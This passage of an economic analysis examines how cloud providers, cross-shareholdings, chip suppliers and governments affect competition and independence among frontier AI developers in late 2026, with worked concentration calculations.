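The quality of a cloud provider's own models determines how much it would lose if a developer left. Google's Gemini models are the strongest of the cloud providers' own models. Google released its latest flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October 2026. The model tops the benchmark rankings, according to the Chinese report's headline. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the Gemini app has a billion users.

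If Anthropic left, Google could offer cloud customers Gemini instead and use the freed TPU chips to train or run its next version.

Google has reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. It owns a large stake in the company, which accounts for perhaps a fifth of Google's cloud backlog. Google also has its own commitments to meet. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08tn of them in Alphabet's latest filing, some running past 2031. But Google could manage without Anthropic's business, and of the three large clouds, it could most easily withstand a serious dispute with a developer it supplies.

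### Microsoft depends on OpenAI more than on Anthropic

Microsoft would have two fallbacks if OpenAI moved its computing elsewhere. Its licence lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032, and it is building its own models under the name MAI. By July 2026 it had announced more than a dozen new ones, including its first reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1.

Microsoft said on its July call that in Excel, its MAI-Code-1-Flash model gave "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" at a much lower cost. It also said that a small MAI security model, combined with a system of several agents, did better than Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost.

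These comparisons are Microsoft's own and cover common or specialised tasks. They show that Microsoft can replace many expensive requests with cheap ones, which reduces what it pays or owes other developers, but not that it can build a model as capable as the best from OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft told investors that GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, still gave users "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic". It also said in April that it was using OpenAI's technology to improve its products and cut their costs, so some of its progress draws on OpenAI's work.

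Microsoft uses Claude in GitHub Copilot and, since September 2025, in the research tool of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also sells Claude to other companies through its Foundry platform. Nadella said in July that Microsoft had designed its Copilot products so that "any given model at any given time is swappable". If that works as well as he says, Microsoft could remove Claude without rebuilding the products, though users might notice worse answers on the hardest tasks.

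Microsoft would find it much harder to replace OpenAI as a customer. Corden reports an estimate that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier developers, so it would survive the loss, but its AI business would be very different. OpenAI and Microsoft can seriously damage each other, which probably helps explain why they kept renegotiating instead of going to court. Anthropic has less protection because it provides only about 2% of Microsoft's revenue.

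### Amazon needs both developers

Amazon's own models, Nova, are the weakest fallback of the three. Amazon launched them in December 2024 and has sold them largely on price and speed. In 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI and Anthropic up to $75bn between them, which it would have had less reason to do if it expected Nova to lead the field soon.

Amazon also needs both developers to use its Trainium chips. Far fewer companies have software for Trainium than for Nvidia's chips, so Amazon would struggle to find other tenants for data centres full of Trainium chips. This is the hold-up problem from the worked example, and it is probably more serious for Amazon than for Microsoft, which rents out mostly Nvidia chips.

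Amazon is protected mainly by supplying both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic left, Amazon could still sell OpenAI's models and rent its Trainium chips to OpenAI, whose software already has to run on them. The two developers also matter little as customers, because Anthropic's minimum commitment and OpenAI's new $100bn contract together average only about 3% of Amazon's total revenue. Amazon would lose much more as an investor and chip designer than as their supplier.

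### Smaller suppliers have the most to lose

The smaller suppliers have fewer other customers and, except for SpaceX, no frontier models to fall back on. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest customer accounted for 30% of revenue at CoreWeave and 33% at Nebius, another neocloud, in the September quarter. The companies did not name these customers. The customers may not be OpenAI or Anthropic, since large clouds such as Microsoft also rent from neoclouds.

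EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, sees little near-term risk to the large clouds' contracts. But he thinks companies focused on renting out computing could be more exposed if the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand. Oracle has a large software business to support it, but if OpenAI really is half of its backlog, Oracle could hardly refuse to renegotiate if OpenAI ran short of money.

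SpaceX depends on Anthropic for revenue, but its position is much stronger than its 63% suggests, because it will soon be able to end the deal at short notice and train Grok on the computers instead. Broadcom is more exposed, because it has also agreed to let Anthropic pay some of the rent later.

Nscale is in the weakest position because it needs Anthropic's contract to justify building the data centres, and Anthropic could find other suppliers if the centres opened late. Even so, Anthropic could not push the price down far without hurting itself. If Nscale could no longer pay its lenders, the data centres might never open, and Anthropic would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

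## Do investors with stakes in several developers weaken competition between them?

Microsoft and Amazon own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google owns part of Anthropic and sells Gemini models that compete with Claude. In theory, stakes like these give companies less reason to compete. Nobody has measured the effect in AI, but rough calculations suggest that the shares alone would change prices by only a few per cent. The fees that cloud providers earn from selling a rival's models may matter more.

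### How the stakes came to overlap

Until November 2025, no large cloud provider had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia then agreed to invest in Anthropic, and three months later Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI.

Amazon has since paid OpenAI the full $50bn. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (张) relays a Financial Times report of 1 August 2026 that OpenAI had just received the last of the money, although neither of the events meant to trigger its payment had happened. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in April.

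| Investor | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic | Other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23–27% | About 1% | Supplies both and builds its own models |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert | Supplies both and builds its own models |
| Google | None known | 13.4% | Supplies both and builds its own models |
| Nvidia | About 4% | About 2–3% | Makes chips that both use |

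The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Anthropic's final prospectus, so they exclude the extra shares that the banks bought afterwards. Most of the other figures are rough estimates from March 2026 in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler estimated that Microsoft owned 23% of OpenAI after OpenAI's latest funding round, but the figure in Microsoft's accounts was still 27% in June. Siegler also estimated that Microsoft owned 1.3% of Anthropic and Nvidia owned 2.6%, but Anthropic has issued many shares since, and both companies bought more at the listing.

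On these figures, the four companies together own about a third of OpenAI and slightly less of Anthropic. Siegler sees the stakes as hedges that would pay off if the investors' own AI work fell behind.

Nvidia has invested the most widely. It spent $58.1bn on shares in AI companies in nine months, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Many of the companies it owns shares in also buy its chips, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*. Nvidia also invested in xAI in January 2026, as Cen and colleagues record, a month before SpaceX bought xAI. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, so if it has kept those shares, it has stakes in two of Gemini's rivals.

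### Owning part of a rival

A company that owns part of a rival loses a little whenever it takes a customer from that rival. Economists treat this loss as an extra cost of winning the customer:

extra cost = stake × share of lost customers who go to the rival × the rival's margin

The middle term is the fraction of the company's lost customers who would switch to the rival. The margin is the part of the rival's price that is profit.

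Suppose Google owns 14% of Anthropic, 30% of the customers Gemini might lose would go to Claude, and half of Claude's price is profit. Each customer Google wins then costs it an extra 0.14 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.021, or 2.1% of Claude's price, on average. If Google cut its prices and won 100 customers who would each have paid $100 for a rival's model, 30 of them would come from Claude. Anthropic would lose $1,500 of profit, and Google would bear $210 of that through its shares, or $2.10 for each customer it won.

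Only the 14% comes from real data. The extra cost falls to 0.7% if 10% of the customers would otherwise choose Claude, and rises to 4.2% if 60% would. Companies usually pass on only part of a cost increase, so Gemini's price might rise by about 1% in the main example.

The formula counts only the profit on current sales, while the value of Google's shares depends on what investors expect Anthropic to earn over the coming years. At the listing price, those shares were worth about $147bn, according to Lichtenberg. If a very good Gemini model cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Google would lose about $7bn on paper. Google would probably still release the model, because it would expect to earn more than that from leading the market itself.

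Google also loses fees when a customer who bought Claude through its cloud switches to Gemini. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7bn in the first half of 2026. Cloud marketplaces brought in about $7.8bn of sales in that period, so if those fees all went to the clouds, they were at least a third of what customers paid. In the example, if 10 of the 30 Claude customers had bought through Google Cloud, Google would lose about $350 in fees, compared with $210 through its shares. Selling the shares would then remove less than half of its financial incentive to compete less aggressively with Claude.

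Microsoft's income from OpenAI raises a similar question. If OpenAI pays Microsoft the reported 20% of its revenue, Microsoft gets $20 of every $100 a customer spends on OpenAI's models, which is more than its share of the profit. But the payments are capped, reportedly at $38bn. At OpenAI's recent revenue of nearly $50bn a year, they would reach the cap in about four years, before they are due to end. If Microsoft expects to receive the full amount anyway, an extra sale by OpenAI gets it the money sooner but doesn't increase the total.

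### Owning part of both rivals

An investor with stakes in two competing developers gains when their combined profits rise, even if one takes customers from the other. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains the theory that managers, who are supposed to serve their shareholders, have a reason to care about a competitor's profits if those shareholders also own shares in it.

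In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, to take account of this:

modified HHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼsₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ)

The terms sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of developers j and k. The profit weight, βᵢₖ, is investor i's share of k's profits. The control weight, γᵢⱼ, measures investor i's influence over j's decisions. The ratio in brackets is how much j's managers value a dollar of k's profit compared with a dollar of their own company's profit. It is always 1 when j and k are the same company. If no investor owns shares in more than one developer, it is 0 for every pair of different companies, and the formula gives the ordinary HHI.

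Suppose two developers each have half the market, so the ordinary HHI is 5,000. One investor owns 20% of both, a different founder owns the other 80% of each, and votes are proportional to shares. The ratio is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.059, so each developer values a dollar of the other's profit at about 6 cents. The modified HHI is 5,000 + 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.059, or about 5,294.

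| Owners of the other 80% | Does the common investor have votes? | Value of a dollar of the rival's profit | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder at each developer | Yes | 6 cents | About 5,294 |
| Thousands of tiny shareholders | Yes | Nearly $1 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Either | No | Nothing | 5,000 |

The middle row shows a weakness of the measure. When the other shareholders are thousands of tiny holders, the formula treats an investor with 20% as if it ran both companies, and rates the market as a monopoly. But managers might ignore the investor, or the small shareholders might vote together.

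If an investor's shares carry no votes, its control weight is zero and the increase in the index disappears. This describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at Anthropic fairly well, since the founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes. But an investor can still have influence through contracts, and the formula omits that influence unless someone adds it to the control weights.

Because Google owns part of Anthropic, it benefits less when Gemini takes business from Claude, whether or not its shares carry votes. Google sets Gemini's prices itself, so it can act on its financial interest in Claude without any influence over Anthropic. Non-voting shares therefore protect Anthropic's decisions from Google's influence but don't strengthen Google's incentive to compete.

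### What would a common owner want?

Microsoft has a stake of about 25% in OpenAI and 1% in Anthropic, so it would gain as much from a dollar of OpenAI's profit as from $25 of Anthropic's. It therefore has little reason to want OpenAI to compete less aggressively with Anthropic. Amazon would prefer an equally profitable customer to choose Anthropic, because a dollar of profit there is worth nearly three times as much to Amazon as a dollar at OpenAI, or almost five times as much if all its notes convert.

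Amazon has no known power to make OpenAI give up customers. But it could favour Anthropic through its own decisions, for example by giving Claude a more prominent place on Bedrock. It has a reason to limit any favouritism, because it wants OpenAI to keep renting Amazon's computers and using its Trainium chips.

These investors also profit from competition between the developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic both train larger models to stay ahead, both buy more compute. Nvidia sells the chips, and Amazon has commitments from both developers. An investor that only owned shares might prefer less spending and higher prices, while one that also sells chips could gain more if the developers spend heavily to compete. For the same reason, the suppliers are unlikely to use their stakes to persuade developers to slow down.

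Amazon's investment gave OpenAI new money rather than buying shares from an existing owner, so OpenAI has more to spend on competing with Anthropic. Even if the stake slightly reduced Amazon's interest in the two companies competing hard, the $50bn could still have strengthened competition overall.

### Information about both developers

Overlapping deals can also weaken competition by giving a supplier information about competing developers. The FTC reported that one cloud provider in its study described the information it received from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A provider that supplies two leading developers could receive such information from both and compare their plans.

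If two developers could learn each other's plans through a shared supplier, both could delay an expensive project or avoid a price cut without talking to each other. The information would not always reduce competition, because a developer could also hurry if it knew that a rival was about to release a strong model.

There is no public evidence that Amazon, Microsoft or Google has passed one developer's plans to another. Cloud providers also have a strong commercial reason to keep such plans secret, because customers that did not trust them could place their next orders elsewhere. The more likely risk is that a provider uses the information for its own models. In their study, FTC staff listed as an open question how cloud providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

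Separate teams would help protect confidential information, but they would not remove the effect of the shareholding itself, because Google's executives already know how much of Anthropic the company owns.

### The evidence from airlines

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from US airlines, where the same large investment funds own shares in competing carriers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) used the modified HHI to measure common ownership on individual routes in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They found that fares tended to rise where common ownership increased, and estimated that common ownership made tickets roughly 3% to 7% more expensive.

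"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership", a study of US airlines, found that counting common ownership raised concentration by ten times the increase that US authorities presumed likely to enhance market power. It also found higher fares when it tested ownership changes that resulted from the merger of two large fund managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors. That merger was not about airlines, so its effect on fares should be better evidence of cause than an ordinary correlation.

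Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The modified HHI combines ownership with market shares, and they found that its link with fares came from the market shares. This is a serious objection, because an airline's market share and its fares affect each other whoever owns it. For instance, if demand for one airline rises, it may gain passengers and raise its fares at the same time. They also found that the results depended on how they measured investors' control.

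Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that their critics' test had not properly separated changes in ownership from changes in market share. When they separated the two, they wrote, ownership changes still predicted fares, and their original study had underestimated the effect. The dispute is partly about statistics, but it shows how misleading the modified HHI can be when researchers use it to explain prices.

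*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* also found higher fares where airlines had more owners in common, but lower fares where those owners had larger holdings in other industries. An investor whose other companies buy plane tickets can gain from cheaper travel. Holdings by the three largest fund managers were associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher fares.

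The cloud providers have large interests outside the market for models, so this result seems more relevant to them than the original result. Amazon sells computing to businesses that also buy Claude or OpenAI's models, and cheap, capable models may lead them to spend more with AWS. But a fund manager doesn't compete with the airlines it holds shares in or rent them planes, so neither study can show how much a company like Amazon would affect AI prices.

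Lichtenberg offers a closer precedent. In 1997, Microsoft bought non-voting shares in Apple, a struggling competitor, and Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default web browser on its computers. Microsoft's influence came from that agreement rather than from its shares, and in this respect the arrangement resembles Anthropic's. Apple later became one of Microsoft's strongest rivals, but one case is weak evidence.

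### Are there signs of weaker competition in AI?

Customers can now get the leading models from more cloud providers than before the stakes overlapped. Anthropic says Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. OpenAI has been free to sell on any cloud since April 2026. Amazon's investment gave OpenAI a reason to seek that freedom, so in this case an overlapping stake probably helped end an exclusive arrangement.

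Google does not seem to be holding back its models to protect its stake in Anthropic either. It released Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, around the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, when Google stood to gain if investors valued Claude highly. A single release cannot rule out that Google would have moved faster without the stake.

The effect of ownership on prices is harder to judge. A new model can change the cost of a task by far more than the 2.1% in the example, so a small effect would be almost impossible to see in published prices. Large customers also negotiate discounts that outsiders do not know about.

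The business ties that Cen and colleagues mapped still form separate groups. An algorithm that groups companies that share many partners put OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Google and Nvidia were each in another group. This suggests that the new stakes have not merged the old alliances, although most of the data comes from before the stakes overlapped. The map also cannot show whether prices or release dates changed.

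No published study appears to have estimated how many Gemini customers would otherwise choose Claude, or examined whether Google considers its Anthropic shares when it sets prices. Nor has anyone compared competition between OpenAI and Anthropic before and after Amazon invested in both. That comparison would be difficult, because OpenAI and Microsoft ended their exclusive arrangement only two months after Amazon's deal. Internal pricing documents would be better evidence, and competition authorities could demand them.

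## How many independent frontier developers are there now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the three developers clearly at the frontier in December 2026. Weighted by the compute they use, they are equivalent to 2.9 equal-sized developers if all three are independent, and to about 2.4 after a moderate allowance for the ties between them. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI raises both figures by more than one, so the estimate depends at least as much on which developers count as frontier as on how independent they are.

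### Who is at the frontier?

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many developers' models and combines the results into an index. The current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. These are the best scores available for each developer:

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind the leader |
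|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the top three positions, and the company's November pages on Anthropic's and Meta's models give the scores for Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. OpenAI's score of 62 is GPT-6 Astra's October score of 57 plus the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These articles don't give overall scores for Meta's stronger version of Muse Wonder or SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, but when the index came out on 27 October, no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI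 scored above 50.

A cut-off of ten points behind the leader leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and any cut-off from 4 to 14 points gives the same three. Moonshot qualifies at 19 points and Meta at 21. SpaceXAI probably qualifies at about the same point, since Grok 4.7 scored close to Moonshot's and Meta's models on a test of knowledge work. DeepSeek and Z.ai qualify only at 33 points, a cut-off loose enough to include Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku model.

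Other tests broadly support this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November, and six days later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It describes Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated, so Google's place is the least secure of the three.

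Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so gaps in score can be converted into time. In its data from the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.9, DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.7 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 Beta 148.9. At that rate, DeepSeek was about seven months behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI nearly eight. These estimates are rough, since the 90% interval for DeepSeek's model is ten points wide. DeepSeek's real lag may also be larger, because Epoch AI warns in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

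How close developers seem to the leader can depend on the test. On the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, which relies mostly on private questions or answers, it was 12 points behind on launch day. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* placed six developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, in the top tier of a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Anthropic led DeepSeek by 79 points, which on this scale means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Ordinary users may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in a long research task.

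The order also changes quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Less than eight weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first. Google had the chips and researchers to recover, and Meta and SpaceXAI might do the same. The effective number is therefore worth calculating both for the three current leaders and for the five developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated (the three leaders plus Meta and SpaceXAI).

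### If every developer is independent

At the end of 2025, the three leaders together used compute equal to about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 38.6% of that, Google DeepMind 35.1% and Anthropic 26.4%, so the effective number is:

N = 1/(0.386² + 0.351² + 0.264²) = 1/0.341 = 2.93

For all five developers, the shares are 28.4% for OpenAI, 25.8% for Google DeepMind, 19.4% for Anthropic, 16.3% for Meta and 10.0% for SpaceXAI. Their squares add up to 0.222, so N is 4.51.

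Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, but the uncertainty has little effect on N. If Google DeepMind used 2.55 million H100-equivalents, the top of its 90% interval, N for the three leaders would fall only to 2.74. The age of the estimates matters more, because growth has been very fast in the year since they were made, and especially because Anthropic now gets much of its compute from SpaceX.

There is no estimate of Moonshot's compute. All Chinese companies together owned only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Moonshot's share was probably small. If it used a hypothetical 200,000, N for the wider group would rise from 4.51 to 4.78.

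### Revenue and usage

Measuring by revenue gives a similar result for the leaders but ranks them in a different order. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68bn in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was approaching $50bn. For those two companies alone, N is 1.95. Google does not disclose its revenue from Gemini. If that revenue were $10bn a year, N for the three companies would be 2.27, and at $30bn it would be 2.73.

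The revenue figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces in full, while OpenAI excludes them. Correcting for this would bring their revenues closer together and raise N slightly.

Anthropic would probably come last by number of users. OpenAI and Google's Gemini app each have about a billion users. If Claude had 100 million, again an invented figure, N would be about 2.2.

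OpenRouter usage gives the 8.7 calculated earlier because its customers also send many requests to cheaper models well behind the frontier. Akimitsu notes that a concentration index is misleading when it covers products that buyers cannot easily substitute for each other. A business that needs a model for difficult research could not replace Claude Fable 5.2 with one that scores 32, so the three-developer figures are more useful for this purpose.

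### If each developer belongs to its largest cloud supplier

Under this reading, the supplier is the real decision-maker, so developers assigned to the same supplier have their shares added together. Google DeepMind is assigned to Google. OpenAI can be assigned to Microsoft, its largest supplier so far, or to Oracle, with which it has its largest known contract. The choice makes no difference because neither company has a frontier model of its own in the count.

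Anthropic's assignment matters much more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* names Amazon and Google as its main suppliers without saying which is larger. If Anthropic belongs to Amazon, the three developers become three clouds with the same shares, and N is still 2.93. If it belongs to Google, Google's share becomes 61.4%:

N = 1/(0.386² + 0.614²) = 1/0.526 = 1.90

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3bn with Google and $110bn with Amazon. But Amazon's contract runs almost three years longer, and SpaceX may have supplied Anthropic with more than either in late 2026. Assigning Anthropic to SpaceX leaves the three-developer figure at 2.93 but lowers the five-developer figure from 4.51 to 3.83, because SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI.

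Treating the cloud providers as the decision-makers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of decision-makers. That number falls only if one company makes the decisions for two frontier developers, and among the three leaders, only Google plausibly could.

### If developers are partly dependent

Anthropic has several suppliers, so assigning all of it to one overstates its tie to that supplier. The similarity-adjusted formula instead gives each pair of companies a value from 0 (independent) to 1 (acting as one).

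Google accounts for about 44% of Anthropic's minimum cloud commitments. If this gives Google a power of 0.4 over Anthropic, and Anthropic has none over Google, the average for the pair is 0.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such direct tie, but Amazon and Microsoft supply both with compute, which might justify 0.1. Google also supplies OpenAI with some compute, so Google and OpenAI get 0.05.

| Pair | Low | Central | High |
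|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI and Google | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Effective number** | **2.78** | **2.43** | **1.92** |

In the central case, the sum is:

0.341 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.351 × 0.264 + 0.1 × 0.386 × 0.264 + 0.05 × 0.386 × 0.351) = 0.412

One divided by 0.412 is 2.43. The high value of 0.5 for Google and Anthropic would mean that Google could stop Anthropic completely and Anthropic had no power over Google. The contracts described earlier make that unlikely, since Anthropic has several other suppliers and Google cannot vote its Anthropic shares.

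For the wider group, the pair of SpaceXAI and Anthropic also needs a value, and 0.2 seems reasonable given how much compute SpaceX provides. Google rents capacity to Meta and from SpaceX, so the Google-Meta and Google-SpaceXAI pairs each get 0.05. The effective number of independent developers is then 3.64.

### If one supplier withdraws

The withdrawal test gives a developer a year to recover from losing any one supplier. Google passes easily because it owns its computers.

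OpenAI currently seems to depend on Microsoft more than its contracts suggest. Microsoft has only about 35% of OpenAI's known commitments, but it earned about $10bn from OpenAI in the September quarter. If $2bn to $2.5bn of that was Microsoft's reported 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, the rest, close to $8bn, was probably for computing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50bn on compute in 2026, or $12.5bn in an average quarter, so Microsoft may still supply around 60%. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI's total spending probably rose during the year.

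SpaceX seems to be Anthropic's largest supplier by current spending, accounting for about half of the total. It charges more than long-term suppliers do, so it probably provides less than half of Anthropic's chips.

How long recovery takes depends on how fast the other suppliers can add capacity:

time in years = ln(1/(1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Loss | If capacity grows fourfold a year | If capacity doubles each year |
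|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loses 60% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Anthropic loses 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but part of that growth came from Microsoft. The remaining suppliers might not be able to match it, particularly in a shortage.

Neither developer would have to replace everything to pass, though. Anthropic finished 2025 with about a third less compute than OpenAI and has the leading model a year later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, so it could give more of it to its next model by serving fewer customers. That would be very expensive, but it would keep the company at the frontier.

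All three probably pass the test, though Anthropic and OpenAI would face serious delays. If other suppliers had almost no computing capacity to rent, both could fail the test, leaving only Google. Meta and SpaceXAI would also pass because they own large computing fleets. Including them, there are five independent developers if Anthropic and OpenAI pass and three if both fail.

| Reading | Three leaders | With Meta and SpaceXAI |
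|---|---|---|
| Every developer independent | 2.93 | 4.51 |
| Each assigned to its largest supplier, Anthropic to Amazon | 2.93 | 4.51 |
| The same, with Anthropic assigned to Google | 1.90 | 3.10 |
| Partial dependence, central values | 2.43 | 3.64 |
| Withdrawal test | 3, or 1 in a severe shortage | 5, or 3 in a severe shortage |

Changing the amount of spare capacity changes the withdrawal count by two, as does switching between the two groups. The effective number depends most on which developers are included. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI raises it by about 1.6 when all developers are treated as independent, while assigning Anthropic to Google instead of Amazon lowers it by 1.0. Small differences in the values used for partial dependence have much less effect.

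### Are the clouds the poles, or the developers?

Researchers linked to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, have made the best-known case that AI developers depend on cloud providers. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in MIT Technology Review in December 2023 that almost every AI start-up and laboratory relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which provide the computers for training models and control access to many of the customers. In a 2023 report, which Akimitsu cites, Jai Vipra and Myers West wrote that one or a few firms monopolise key points in the supply chain for computing.

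Cen and colleagues explain that companies controlling scarce resources can set prices and indirectly control risks further down the supply chain. By this argument, a cloud provider can influence a developer without giving it orders. The developer may drop a plan because it expects the provider to object, and no outsider would see a refusal. The argument also applies to open-weight models, since anyone can download one but few can afford the computers to train or run it at scale.

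The AI Now position was strong in 2023, when OpenAI could use only Azure, but it is weaker now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have several suppliers. It also does not easily explain why Microsoft and Amazon, which both own far more computing power than Anthropic, have no model among the leaders. Epoch AI judges their internal laboratories to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Microsoft and Amazon still need to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so owning data centres is not enough to make a company a pole.

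If cloud providers could stop the developers that rent from them, OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer count as independent. Microsoft and Amazon would not replace them, because being able to block a model does not mean a company can build one. Of the three leaders, only Google would remain. The stronger version of the AI Now argument therefore implies only one independent developer at today's frontier, which is more worrying than a contest between three clouds.

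The opposite view is that the developers themselves hold the power. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC came close to this view when he described AI as a challenge to the big technology companies. Belfield includes developers that rent their compute among the few companies that governments need to regulate.

The strongest support for this view is that skilled researchers and good methods seem harder to buy than computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept producing leading models while changing and adding suppliers, and they have released products that compete directly with their investors' products. The view is weaker on timing, because a developer can be free to choose its next model and still have to wait months for the chips to train it. That delay makes a value of 0.2 for Google and Anthropic more believable than zero.

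The developer view fits the evidence better, except for Google, which is both a cloud provider and a developer and doesn't need another provider's permission.

### The cases for chipmakers and governments

Akimitsu argues that people worried about concentration in AI should look at the suppliers behind AI chips rather than at AI developers. On his figures, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, has an HHI of 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal firms. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processors together, has an HHI of 8,100, or 1.2 firms. Lithography machines for printing the most advanced chips have an HHI of 10,000, because only ASML makes them. All three markets are more concentrated than the wider group of frontier developers, and packaging and lithography are more concentrated than the three leaders in every reading above except the severe shortage.

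He adds that the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. A missing component could stop the whole project, but each of these inputs is such a small part of the finished product's cost that even a large price rise would have little effect on a data centre's total cost.

This makes ASML and the packaging company TSMC extremely important, but they do not count as poles here because they do not build frontier models. A production stoppage would not give TSMC control of Claude.

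Nvidia comes closer, because it decides which customers get scarce chips, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and trains its own models. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, Google could continue with its TPUs, and Anthropic could shift work to TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI would have more trouble, although existing data centres would keep running. If the test lasted several years instead of one, Google would probably pass and Anthropic might. The others' results would depend on how quickly they could get chips from AMD, Broadcom or Amazon.

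The same concentration could make AI easier for governments to regulate. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. A government could therefore let companies collect large numbers of advanced chips only if they followed safety rules. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve some training runs in advance and decide whether high-risk models may be released.

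Governments have already used some of this power. The US Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within about a day. No cloud investor is known to have done the same. If developers are counted by the country whose government can stop a release, all three leaders are American and the effective number is 1. Even if every Chinese-owned AI chip were used for frontier models and China counted as a full competitor to the five American developers, the number would be only about 1.3.

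But stopping a model is different from building one. The US government couldn't easily have told Anthropic how to train a better Fable 5, and the courts have limited what it can do to the company. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint public–private project. A government running such a project would be a pole in the full sense. For now, it is more accurate to say that governments have a veto over several poles at once. That veto would matter a great deal to a country hoping to choose among American suppliers, because all three might become unavailable on the same day.

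### Does the same dependence exist in China?

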